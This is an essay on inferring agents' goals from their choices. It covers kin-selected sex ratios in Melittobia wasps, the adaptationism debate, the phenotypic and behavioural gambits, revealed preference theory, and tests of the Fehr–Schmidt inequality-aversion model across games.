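*Melittobia* males do fight to the death, and *Individual sex ratios and offspring emergence patterns in a parasitoid wasp* suggested that this explains why mothers produce so few sons. But according to *Inexplicably female biased sex ratios in Melittobia wasps*, females who produced 10% or 20% sons had higher fitness than those who produced the usual, smaller proportion. This counts against the idea that extra sons are worthless. It also left a harder puzzle, because mothers seemed able to raise their fitness easily by producing more sons, yet didn't. An observer could reasonably have concluded that each mother was serving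 the group rather than maximising her own descendants.

Abe, Iritani and colleagues (2021), in *A solution to a sex ratio puzzle in Melittobia wasps*, found that the proportion of sons a mother produces depends on whether she has dispersed. A female *Melittobia australica* may stay near the host where she emerged or disperse to a new patch. Females that stay lay their eggs alongside close relatives, and about 2% of their offspring are sons, however many mothers there are. Females that disperse meet unrelated females, and they produce more sons when more mothers share the host. This increase rules out a fixed inability to produce sons and counts against the group goal.

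The earlier calculation for Hamilton's model shows why relatives matter. Let ρ be the value to a mother of another mother's offspring, as a fraction of the value of her own. With n mothers on the host, the average value to her of the offspring there is

R = 1/n + ρ(n − 1)/n.

If there are m females per male, replacing a daughter with a son changes her inclusive fitness by

−1 + m − R − mR.

This is the earlier expression with R in place of 1/n. The matings that other males lose now matter to her more, because some of those males are her nephews. Setting the sum to zero gives m = (1 + R)/(1 − R), and the best share of sons is

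r* = (1 − ρ)(n − 1)/(2n).

For seven unrelated mothers this is 43%. It falls to 21% if ρ is one half, the value for full sisters in a species with inheritance like ours and no inbreeding. It falls to 2% only if ρ is about 0.95. Repeated inbreeding can make relatives much more alike than ordinary sisters, but 0.95 is still very high.

The formula also leaves out some of the wasps' biology. Daughters who stay nearby compete with each other for hosts, which makes extra daughters less valuable and favours sons. But *Melittobia* females may also help each other. They fight off mites that live with the host species, and young females tunnel out of the host's nest together. Iritani and colleagues showed mathematically that such cooperation can favour even fewer sons, but acknowledge that a large gap remains between their predictions and the data. Relatedness explains which females respond to the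 presence of other females much better than it explains the exact 2% figure.

Abe and colleagues think that the females cannot recognise relatives directly and use their own dispersal as a cue. This would explain why the laboratory experiments misled researchers. Laboratory conditions resemble those of a female that has not dispersed, so she produces few sons even if the experimenter has put her with strangers. Among strangers, she would have more descendants if she produced more sons. But her goal could still be to maximise her inclusive fitness, because the mistake would come from her information.

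### The dispute over adaptationism

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticized this style of research in 1979, charging that when one adaptive explanation failed, biologists replaced it with another and never asked whether the trait was an adaptation at all. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (Potochnik, 2008) mentions some of the alternatives to adaptation they listed. In a small population, for example, a less favourable gene can take over by chance, and a useful mutation can disappear while it is still rare.

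John Maynard Smith, one of the biologists who introduced the ESS, defended optimality models in 1978. He argued that testing a model tests its specific assumptions, such as what the animal can do and what it maximises, and not the general idea that natural selection optimises. On this view, replacing a failed assumption is ordinary scientific practice, and the history of the digger wasp models supports him. But the defence also implies that a model's success is no evidence for the general idea, because its failure would have been no evidence against it.

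Dawkins's own experience illustrates how confidence in the general idea can discourage research. Adrian Wenner had denied that honeybees use the information about food in another bee's dance. Dawkins was certain that they did, because he thought bees would not perform such an elaborate and time-consuming dance for nothing. Later experiments showed that he was right, but he admits that he would have been too sure of the answer to run them himself.

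Orzack and Sober wanted to test the general idea too. They distinguish three claims about a trait: that natural selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection alone is enough to explain it and the trait is locally optimal. A locally optimal trait is the best of the variants that could realistically arise in that population. Potochnik illustrates this with kangaroos. Even if running on two legs were better than hopping, the first changes towards running would make a kangaroo move worse, so a useful model would not include running among the options.

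According to Orzack and Sober, most studies support only the claim that selection was important, because researchers check whether the data follow the predicted trend and leave the rest to personal judgment. They found that biologists looking at the same data on *Nasonia* sex ratios had described the fit as showing "incredible precision" and as having "a great deal of scatter". They propose a stricter test with two parts:

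- The model's numerical predictions must match the data to within sampling error.
- Individuals must not differ significantly in how well they match.

The second part deals with the problem Orzack raised about averages in the fig wasp studies. Suppose a model predicts that wasps should dig 60% of the time. A population could match this if every wasp digs 60% of the time, or if 60% of wasps always dig and the rest always enter. Each wasp uses the predicted strategy only in the first case.

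Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets that allowed both checks. The New Hampshire digger wasps passed, since individuals did not differ significantly in how often they dug and entered. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a female makes only about 12 such decisions in her life. A wasp that digs with probability 60% will dig between five and nine times in 12 about 86% of the time, so wasps with true probabilities of 50% and 70% would be hard to tell apart. Orzack and Sober also warn that studying too few individuals makes them look more alike than they are.

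The other set compared 12 strains of *Nasonia*, each descended from a single female. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but none matched the predictions closely enough, and the strains differed from one another. Orzack and Sober concluded that selection had been important but that the sex ratios were not optimal. They suggested that 40 or 50 such studies might settle whether most traits are locally optimal, and they would accept that view if 45 of 50 traits passed.

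The result can depend on the choice of statistical test. If an investigator enters Hamilton's prediction for a lone mother as exactly zero sons, a single son makes the usual measure of misfit infinite, even if the rest of the data fit well. Orzack and Sober acknowledge this problem and ask only that researchers state which test they used, so that others can apply the same one.

Robert Brandon and Mark Rausher replied to the proposal in 1996, and Orzack and Sober answered them the same year. Potochnik cites all three articles on the demanding evidence needed to claim that a trait is optimal. For such a claim, even a small error can be a sign that something other than selection was at work, and the model should predict at least as accurately as models that include genetics and chance. But she argues that biologists seldom claim optimality. They usually want to know whether a model correctly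 represents selection's role, which it can do even if the trait falls short of the optimum.

Inferring a goal usually needs only this weaker claim. The *Nasonia* strains failed the strict test, but a change in the predicted direction is still evidence against a rival goal that predicts no change. Small departures from the optimum matter much more when an investigator wants to estimate exactly how much an agent values something, because they directly affect the estimate.

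### When the genetics get in the way

Most of the biological models so far treat behaviour as if each type produced more of its own type. Biologists call this assumption the phenotypic gambit. They work out which phenotype, or set of observable traits, has the highest fitness and ignore the genes that produce it. *The phenotypic gambit* (Rubin, 2016) shows that ignoring how genes map onto traits can make the prediction qualitatively wrong, even in the long run.

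The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier illustrates the problem. Suppose one gene with two versions, A and a, controls behaviour. Animals with one copy of each version (Aa) defect, and animals with two copies of the same version (AA or aa) cooperate. The gambit still predicts that every animal will defect.

In fact, the population settles with both versions of the gene equally common. Half of all newborns are then Aa and defect, while the other half are AA or aa and cooperate. Cooperators get 3 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2, and defectors get 4 or 2, an average of 3. Defectors therefore leave 50% more young than cooperators, but half the young of two Aa parents are AA or aa, so the next generation is again half cooperators.

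An observer who relied on the gambit might conclude that half the animals valued their partners' payoffs at least half as much as their own, when none of them did. The error also depends on which mutations have occurred, because a new mutation that made all its carriers defect would spread.

Blaming genetics can be as easy an excuse as inventing a new goal, but an investigator can test this explanation by breeding the animals. If it is correct, two AA parents or two aa parents will have only cooperating young, while an AA parent and an aa parent will have only defecting young, even though both parents cooperate. If no pair of cooperators ever produced a brood of defectors, the investigator would have to drop the explanation.

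### Criteria for an honest revision

An investigator who tries enough revisions will probably find one that fits by luck. If 20 false revisions each have an independent 5% chance of fitting the data, the chance that at least one will fit is 64%.

A revision should be supported by evidence other than the choices it has to explain. Orzack and Sober require this of any new constraint, and it applies equally to a new goal or belief. For *Melittobia*, some of this evidence came from genetic markers. If n unrelated mothers contribute equally to a host and the young mate at random, 1/n of matings will be between siblings. *Development of microsatellite markers and estimation of inbreeding frequency in the parasitoid wasp Melittobia* estimated that share at 87% in one Japanese population, which implies only 1.15 mothers per host. But the comparable average from field counts of females on hosts was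 2.29. The study suggested that the mothers might be relatives, or that some might contribute far more young than others. The genetic evidence did not settle which was true, but it gave researchers a reason, independent of the puzzling sex ratios, to consider relatedness.

**The revision should make a new prediction that could fail.** If relatedness explains the sex ratios of *Melittobia*, it should also affect sex ratios in other wasps that can detect it. *Adjustment of sex allocation to co-foundress number and kinship under local mate competition* derives how many sons mothers should produce if they respond to both the number of other mothers and their relatedness. Its predictions agree with an experiment that varied both in the wasp *Goniozus nephantidis*. The effect size of relatedness in that experiment was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.3 in all seven studies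 of other insects and mites in an earlier survey. The idea therefore applies beyond *Melittobia*, though many species seem to respond only weakly to kinship.

Sometimes no available revision meets these requirements, and the investigator should then leave the failure unexplained. Brockmann and colleagues reported that their second model did not fit the Michigan wasps. Someone could defend the model by supposing that those wasps had recently moved into new conditions and had not yet adapted. Supporting that explanation would require separate evidence of the move, and the wasps' mix of digging and entering would have to shift towards the predicted mix over later generations.

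## What a successful match does and does not show

Suppose one goal predicts an agent's choices, rival goals predict different ones, and the investigator has found no belief or constraint that would explain the choices equally well. The investigator can then write down a payoff function for the agent. Some economists and philosophers regard that function as only a summary of the choices, while others think it represents preferences that produced them. The disagreement matters most when the investigator wants to predict what the agent will do in a different game.

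### Do payoffs explain choices or only describe them?

Ken Binmore thinks that payoffs only describe consistent choice. In passages that Lehtinen quotes, Binmore explains how a theorist fills in the payoffs for a Prisoner's Dilemma between Adam and Eve. If Adam would defect knowing that Eve will cooperate, the theorist gives him a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating in that case. The theorist does the same for the case where Adam knows that Eve will defect. If Adam would defect in both cases, he will defect whatever he expects of Eve, as long as he is consistent. Binmore considers it nonsense to say that Adam defects because the payoff is higher, since the theorist made it higher only after learning that he would defect.

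This account needs no assumptions about psychology. It also discourages theorists from changing the payoffs partway through an argument, and Lehtinen agrees that such changes are worth preventing.

Lehtinen objects that nobody makes these choices in the game itself. Adam doesn't know what Eve will do, so he chooses between two strategies, never directly between two outcomes. Darcy likewise can never choose between Elizabeth's acceptance and her refusal. Lehtinen adds that if the theorist may consider choices outside the game, we could also ask whether Adam would choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection. He would, but that doesn't mean he will cooperate. Predicting a choice from payoffs always requires a solution concept, and whether players follow it is an empirical question.

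The objection succeeds against anyone who defines a game's payoffs by the play in that same game, but it is less effective against an experimenter who measures the payoffs separately. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* (Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, 2010), people played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second player knew what the first had done. If the first player cooperated, 38% of second players cooperated too, although defecting would have earned them £17 instead of £14. If the first player defected, 94% of second players defected. These are very nearly the choices that Binmore's method requires. But people may cooperate when they have seen the other player do so and not when they only hope for it, so payoffs measured this way may not apply when both players move at once.

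Binmore's account also has trouble with mistakes. Many people in public-goods games gave money to computers, at least partly because they misunderstood the game. A theorist who infers payoffs directly from those choices would have to conclude that the players valued giving to computers. Binmore avoids this by expecting players to maximise their payoffs only once they have finished learning, but then he needs more than a single choice to tell a mistake from a settled preference.

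According to Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), Hausman takes a preference to be an overall comparison, in which an agent judges one option better than another given everything it considers relevant. Preferences and beliefs together explain the choice. Dietrich and List (2012) compare preferences to electrons, which are real even though nobody can observe them directly. This view makes good sense of Darcy, who has a ranking he can never act on. It fits a wasp less well, since a wasp may not judge anything at all.

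### Letting a little psychology in

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues for a weaker version of the behavioural view. The theorist must take account of the agent's beliefs when describing the options, but preference can still mean nothing more than choice among them. Suppose a woman walks to the farther of two cafés because she wrongly believes that the nearer one is shut. An observer who lists both cafés as her options will conclude that she prefers the farther one. On Thoma's view, the theorist would leave out the nearer café, because the woman did not think she could go there.

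She keeps the behavioural view mainly because people choose in so many ways. They act from habit, on impulse, out of duty or after long thought, and psychologists still disagree about how these processes work. A theory of consistent choice can cover them all, and researchers have applied it to rats and pigeons too.

Thoma also thinks preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be ordinary states of mind. A person may want coffee, but the theory requires a preference for coffee in the morning, on a day when they aren't running late and there is enough left for their flatmate. Few people have an attitude to anything so specific. She suggests looking at the pattern of choices to infer simpler desires, such as liking coffee and wanting to be considerate, and using those desires to explain the behaviour.

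Thoma's account handles the woman's mistake once the observer knows about it, but it doesn't help the observer discover the mistake. It also doesn't help the observer find out what a proposer expects in the ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer.

Another objection is that if preferring apples just means choosing them, the preference cannot explain the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that an explanation need not identify a cause. On a unificationist view, a theory explains choices by bringing many of them under one pattern. This is a reasonable defence of a payoff function that covers many situations, but it gives little support to one fitted to a single game, where there is little to unify. Critics remain unconvinced, and Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds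 it surprising that the theory has lasted so long.

A payoff function fitted to past choices implies nothing about a new game unless the agent's preferences stay the same. According to Lehtinen, Binmore treats this stability as an implicit assumption of revealed preference theory. The assumption needs testing, and testing it requires deciding which outcomes in the two games count as the same.

### What counts as the same outcome

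Amartya Sen gave an example in 1993 of a guest who takes nothing when there is one apple in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. If the options are described as "an apple" and "nothing", these choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference. Binmore replies that this describes the options badly. The guest likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one, so taking the last apple and taking one of two are different outcomes, and the choices are consistent.

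Lehtinen points out that if theorists may always redescribe the options in this way, no choice can violate the axiom. Theorists also draw the new description from their knowledge of good manners, which they could not have learned from the choices alone.

Even choices that satisfy the axiom can be misleading. In another of Lehtinen's examples, a man who hates milk has heard that his hosts will be offended if he drinks fewer than two glasses. He drinks two on one visit but manages only one on the next. If the options are described as "milk" and "no milk", his choices are consistent, and an observer would expect him to drink milk at home, where he always refuses it. A theorist who reconsiders how the options are described only when the axiom fails would not notice the problem.

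In games, the value of an outcome can also depend on what the other player might have done instead. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher showed this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (working paper 1999, published 2003). Proposers in four small ultimatum games had ten units to divide. They could always offer 8/2, keeping eight and giving the responder two, but the alternative offer differed from game to game.

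| Proposer's alternative to 8/2 | Responders who rejected 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 27% |
| None | 18% |
| 10/0 | 9% |

If responders cared only about how much money each player received, these four rates should have been about the same. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) explains the difference by what an offer reveals about the proposer's intentions. Offering 2 looks unfriendly from someone who could have offered 5, and fairly kind from someone whose only alternative was to offer nothing. But 18% rejected the offer even when the proposer had no choice, so intentions can't be the whole explanation.

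A theorist could fit all four rates by treating "2 from someone who could have offered 5" as a separate outcome. Binmore does the same with the apple, and this approach would be just as uninformative if it fitted only the data that prompted it. But it also predicts that people will react less strongly when chance picks the offer, because chance has no intentions. Falk and Fischbacher report an experiment in which responses to the same first-player action were significantly weaker when a random device determined it, though most people still responded to some extent. The apple case can be tested in the same way. If manners explain the refusal, the guest should take the last apple on hearing that there are more in the kitchen.

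A more detailed description can also predict behaviour without explaining it. Sterelny's *From fitness to utility* discusses societies where parents prefer sons even though women are scarce. A theorist could model these parents as getting a higher payoff from sons, and there may be good independent evidence that they have this preference. But the model would not explain the puzzle of why the preference arose or persists.

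### The Fehr–Schmidt payoff function

One way to avoid a new description for every game is to propose a single formula and use it in many of them. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A theory of fairness, competition and cooperation*, proposed that people dislike inequality. For two players, where x is a player's own money and y is the other's, the payoff is

x − α(y − x) if the player has less, and x − β(x − y) if the player has more.

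The parameter α measures envy, the dislike of being behind, and β measures guilt, the dislike of being ahead. A player with α = β = 0 cares only about their own money.

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game receives an offer of a share s, which is less than half. Accepting leaves the responder behind by 1 − 2s, so it is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting is worth zero. The responder therefore accepts only if

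s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The smallest acceptable share is 1/3 when α = 1 and 45% when α = 4.5, and it stays below half for every value of α.

An observer can solve the same formula for α. If the smallest share someone accepts is s, then α = s/(1 − 2s), so a person who accepts a quarter but nothing less has an α of 0.5. Every smallest acceptable share below a half has an α that fits it, so finding one is no evidence for the model. The evidence has to come from testing whether the same α predicts the person's choices in another situation.

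The four small ultimatum games are a problem for the formula. It predicts that a responder will accept 2 units out of 10 if α is at most 1/3 and reject them otherwise, whatever else the proposer could have offered. But rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44% across the four games, and no single distribution of α in the population can produce that range.

People don't always dislike inequality, either. Suppose someone will get £4 either way and can decide whether another person gets £4 or £8. With any positive α, the formula predicts that they will choose £4. But Charness and Rabin found that their subjects cared more about increasing everyone's payoffs, especially the lowest, than about reducing differences.

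### Binmore and Shaked's criticism

Binmore has long argued that a payoff function fitted to one experiment should also work in others. If a function that includes concern for others is fitted to how beginners play the Prisoner's Dilemma, it will fail to predict how they play once they have experience. He therefore prefers to explain their early cooperation by an unconscious social norm.

Lehtinen answers that the hypothesis that people follow an unconscious norm is as psychological as the hypothesis that they dislike inequality, so someone who wants to avoid psychology has no reason to prefer the first. He agrees that results should carry over to other circumstances, but says any sensible scientist would want this, whatever they think payoffs are.

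In 2010 Binmore and Avner Shaked applied this standard to the Fehr–Schmidt model. They argued that data from ultimatum games left too much freedom in choosing the parameters, and that Fehr and Schmidt had not kept the same parameters from one application to the next. If so, some of the model's apparent predictions were fits to known results. Fehr and Schmidt replied the same year that the criticism was unfounded. In 2006 they had reviewed evidence that models of this kind predict average behaviour well in many games.

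Blanco and colleagues give some independent support to the point about ultimatum data. Even an observer who knew how a proposer expected responders to behave could only place β within a broad range from the offer. In their experiment, a proposer who knew how responders would behave should have offered an equal split whatever their β was, so the offers could not have revealed it.

### Do one person's parameters carry over?

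Blanco and colleagues had the same people play four different games and measured α and β separately for each person. They analysed 61 participants, none of whom studied economics. Each played every game once and learned the results only at the end.

They calculated α from the smallest share of £20 that a person would accept as a responder. To find β, they offered each person a series of choices between keeping £20 while a partner got nothing and both receiving £x. Someone who is indifferent when x is 12 would give up £8 to remove a lead of £20, so their β is 8/20, or 0.4.

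These numbers imply predictions for the other games. A proposer who offers £1 more in the ultimatum game loses £1 but reduces their lead by £2. A proposer with a β above 0.5 should therefore keep raising the offer until the shares are equal, whatever they believe about rejection. In the public-goods game, each pound contributed returned 70p to each of the two players. Contributing £1 therefore costs a player 30p and reduces any lead by £1, so nobody with a β below 0.3 should contribute.

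| Prediction | People it applies to | People who made this choice | Of those it applies to | Of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half if β is above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing if β is below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |

(The first row leaves out two people who offered more than half, which the model cannot explain.)

The group totals are close to the predictions, but the wrong people often made the predicted choices. The people to whom the prediction applied did not differ significantly from the others in either row. Envy and guilt were not correlated across people, and 23 of the 61 had a β higher than their α, though Fehr and Schmidt had assumed nobody would. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the model captures different motives in different games, and that someone with one of these motives doesn't necessarily have the others.

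One decision per game is a noisy measure of preferences, so some of the mismatch could come from carelessness or uncertainty, even if everyone's concern for fairness was stable. But in earlier experiments, James Andreoni and John Miller found that most people were consistent across several dictator games in which giving had different costs. A payoff function may therefore carry over to games that closely resemble the first one but fail in strategically different ones.

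*Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* describes a similar separation. People who rejected unfair offers were no more likely than others to be generous or to return a favour in other games, even though rejecting an unfair offer and returning a favour might both look like signs of a single preference for fairness.

The group result is enough for some purposes. Someone designing a public-goods scheme may only need to know roughly how many people will contribute. But an investigator who wants to infer one person's goals needs a payoff function that predicts that person's choices in more than one game.

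### Behaving as if maximising fitness

A *Nasonia* mother who produces close to the predicted share of sons behaves as if she were maximising the number of her descendants. This match doesn't show that anything in her nervous system represents descendants, or that she would find another way to have more of them if her usual behaviour stopped working. Sterelny notes that models of fitness-maximising animals and of people pursuing their own ends use very similar mathematics. The models differ in what the agent maximises and in the mechanism that connects its actions to that end.

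The difference shows when circumstances change. In 1983 Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle species were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base, rather like a female's wing cases. Once on a bottle, the males stayed until the researchers removed them.

Before there were bottles in the beetles' habitat, approaching large, brown, shiny, bumpy objects was probably an excellent way to find females. A male's response to a bottle helps show whether he follows this rule or tries to father offspring by whatever means work, because a male doing the latter should give up after a few failures. But, as with the moths that fly into candles, the beetles' persistence does not show that the species has a goal involving glass.

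Tim Fawcett, Steven Hamblin and Luc-Alain Giraldeau argued in 2013 that biologists too readily assume that an animal's learning and decision rules produce the best behaviour in every situation. They called this assumption the behavioural gambit, by analogy with the phenotypic gambit, which ignores the genetics behind a trait. Selection should favour rules that do well on average across the situations an animal meets, but such a rule may do poorly in a particular situation.

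Suppose an animal searches for food in two patches. If it finds food in a patch, it returns there on its next visit, and otherwise it switches patches. In its usual habitat, exactly one patch contains food, and between visits there is a 10% chance that the food moves to the other patch. By following this rule, the animal finds food on 90% of visits, and no other rule could do better.

An experimenter then puts food in the left patch on a random 75% of visits and in the right patch on a random 25%. The animal now leaves the left patch after 25% of its visits there and the right patch after 75%, so it makes 75% of its visits to the left. It finds food on 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of visits, although it could find food on 75% by always going left. An observer who assumed that every choice was a best response would infer that the right patch had some other attraction, but the animal is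 only using a rule that suits a different habitat.

### People in unfamiliar games

Some economists explain generosity in anonymous laboratory games in much the same way, as a habit players carry over from dealing with people they will meet again. These economists, as Sterelny describes, use this explanation to defend the view that people act as if maximising their own material gain. The defence requires only that people's habits serve their interests in the familiar situations that matter most to their lives, whatever they feel at the time.

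Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiments, that people do care about others and about punishing those who cheat. Experimenters designed these games so that nobody could gain a reputation, and many players cooperated anyway. Gintis and Bowles also doubt that reputation could sustain so much cooperation in real communities, where people often have poor information about one another. For example, people may not know whether a neighbour who refuses to help someone is selfish or is punishing that person for an earlier offence.

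Both sides could be partly right. Sterelny discusses the economist Robert Frank's idea that people benefit from seeming trustworthy, and that the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Selection could then favour people who sincerely care about their partners, because others choose them for profitable ventures. Such a person behaves as if maximising their own gain in ordinary dealings, but gives up some of that gain when an experimenter removes the chance to build a reputation.

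Payoffs that count only the person's own gain and payoffs that include the partner's money could therefore predict ordinary dealings equally well. Their predictions differ when keeping a promise would reduce the person's own gain and the person knows that nobody will find out. Someone who kept promises only for the sake of a good reputation should break this one, while someone who cares enough about the partner should keep it. Someone acting from habit might also keep it at first, but should keep such promises less often after repeatedly getting no reward for them.
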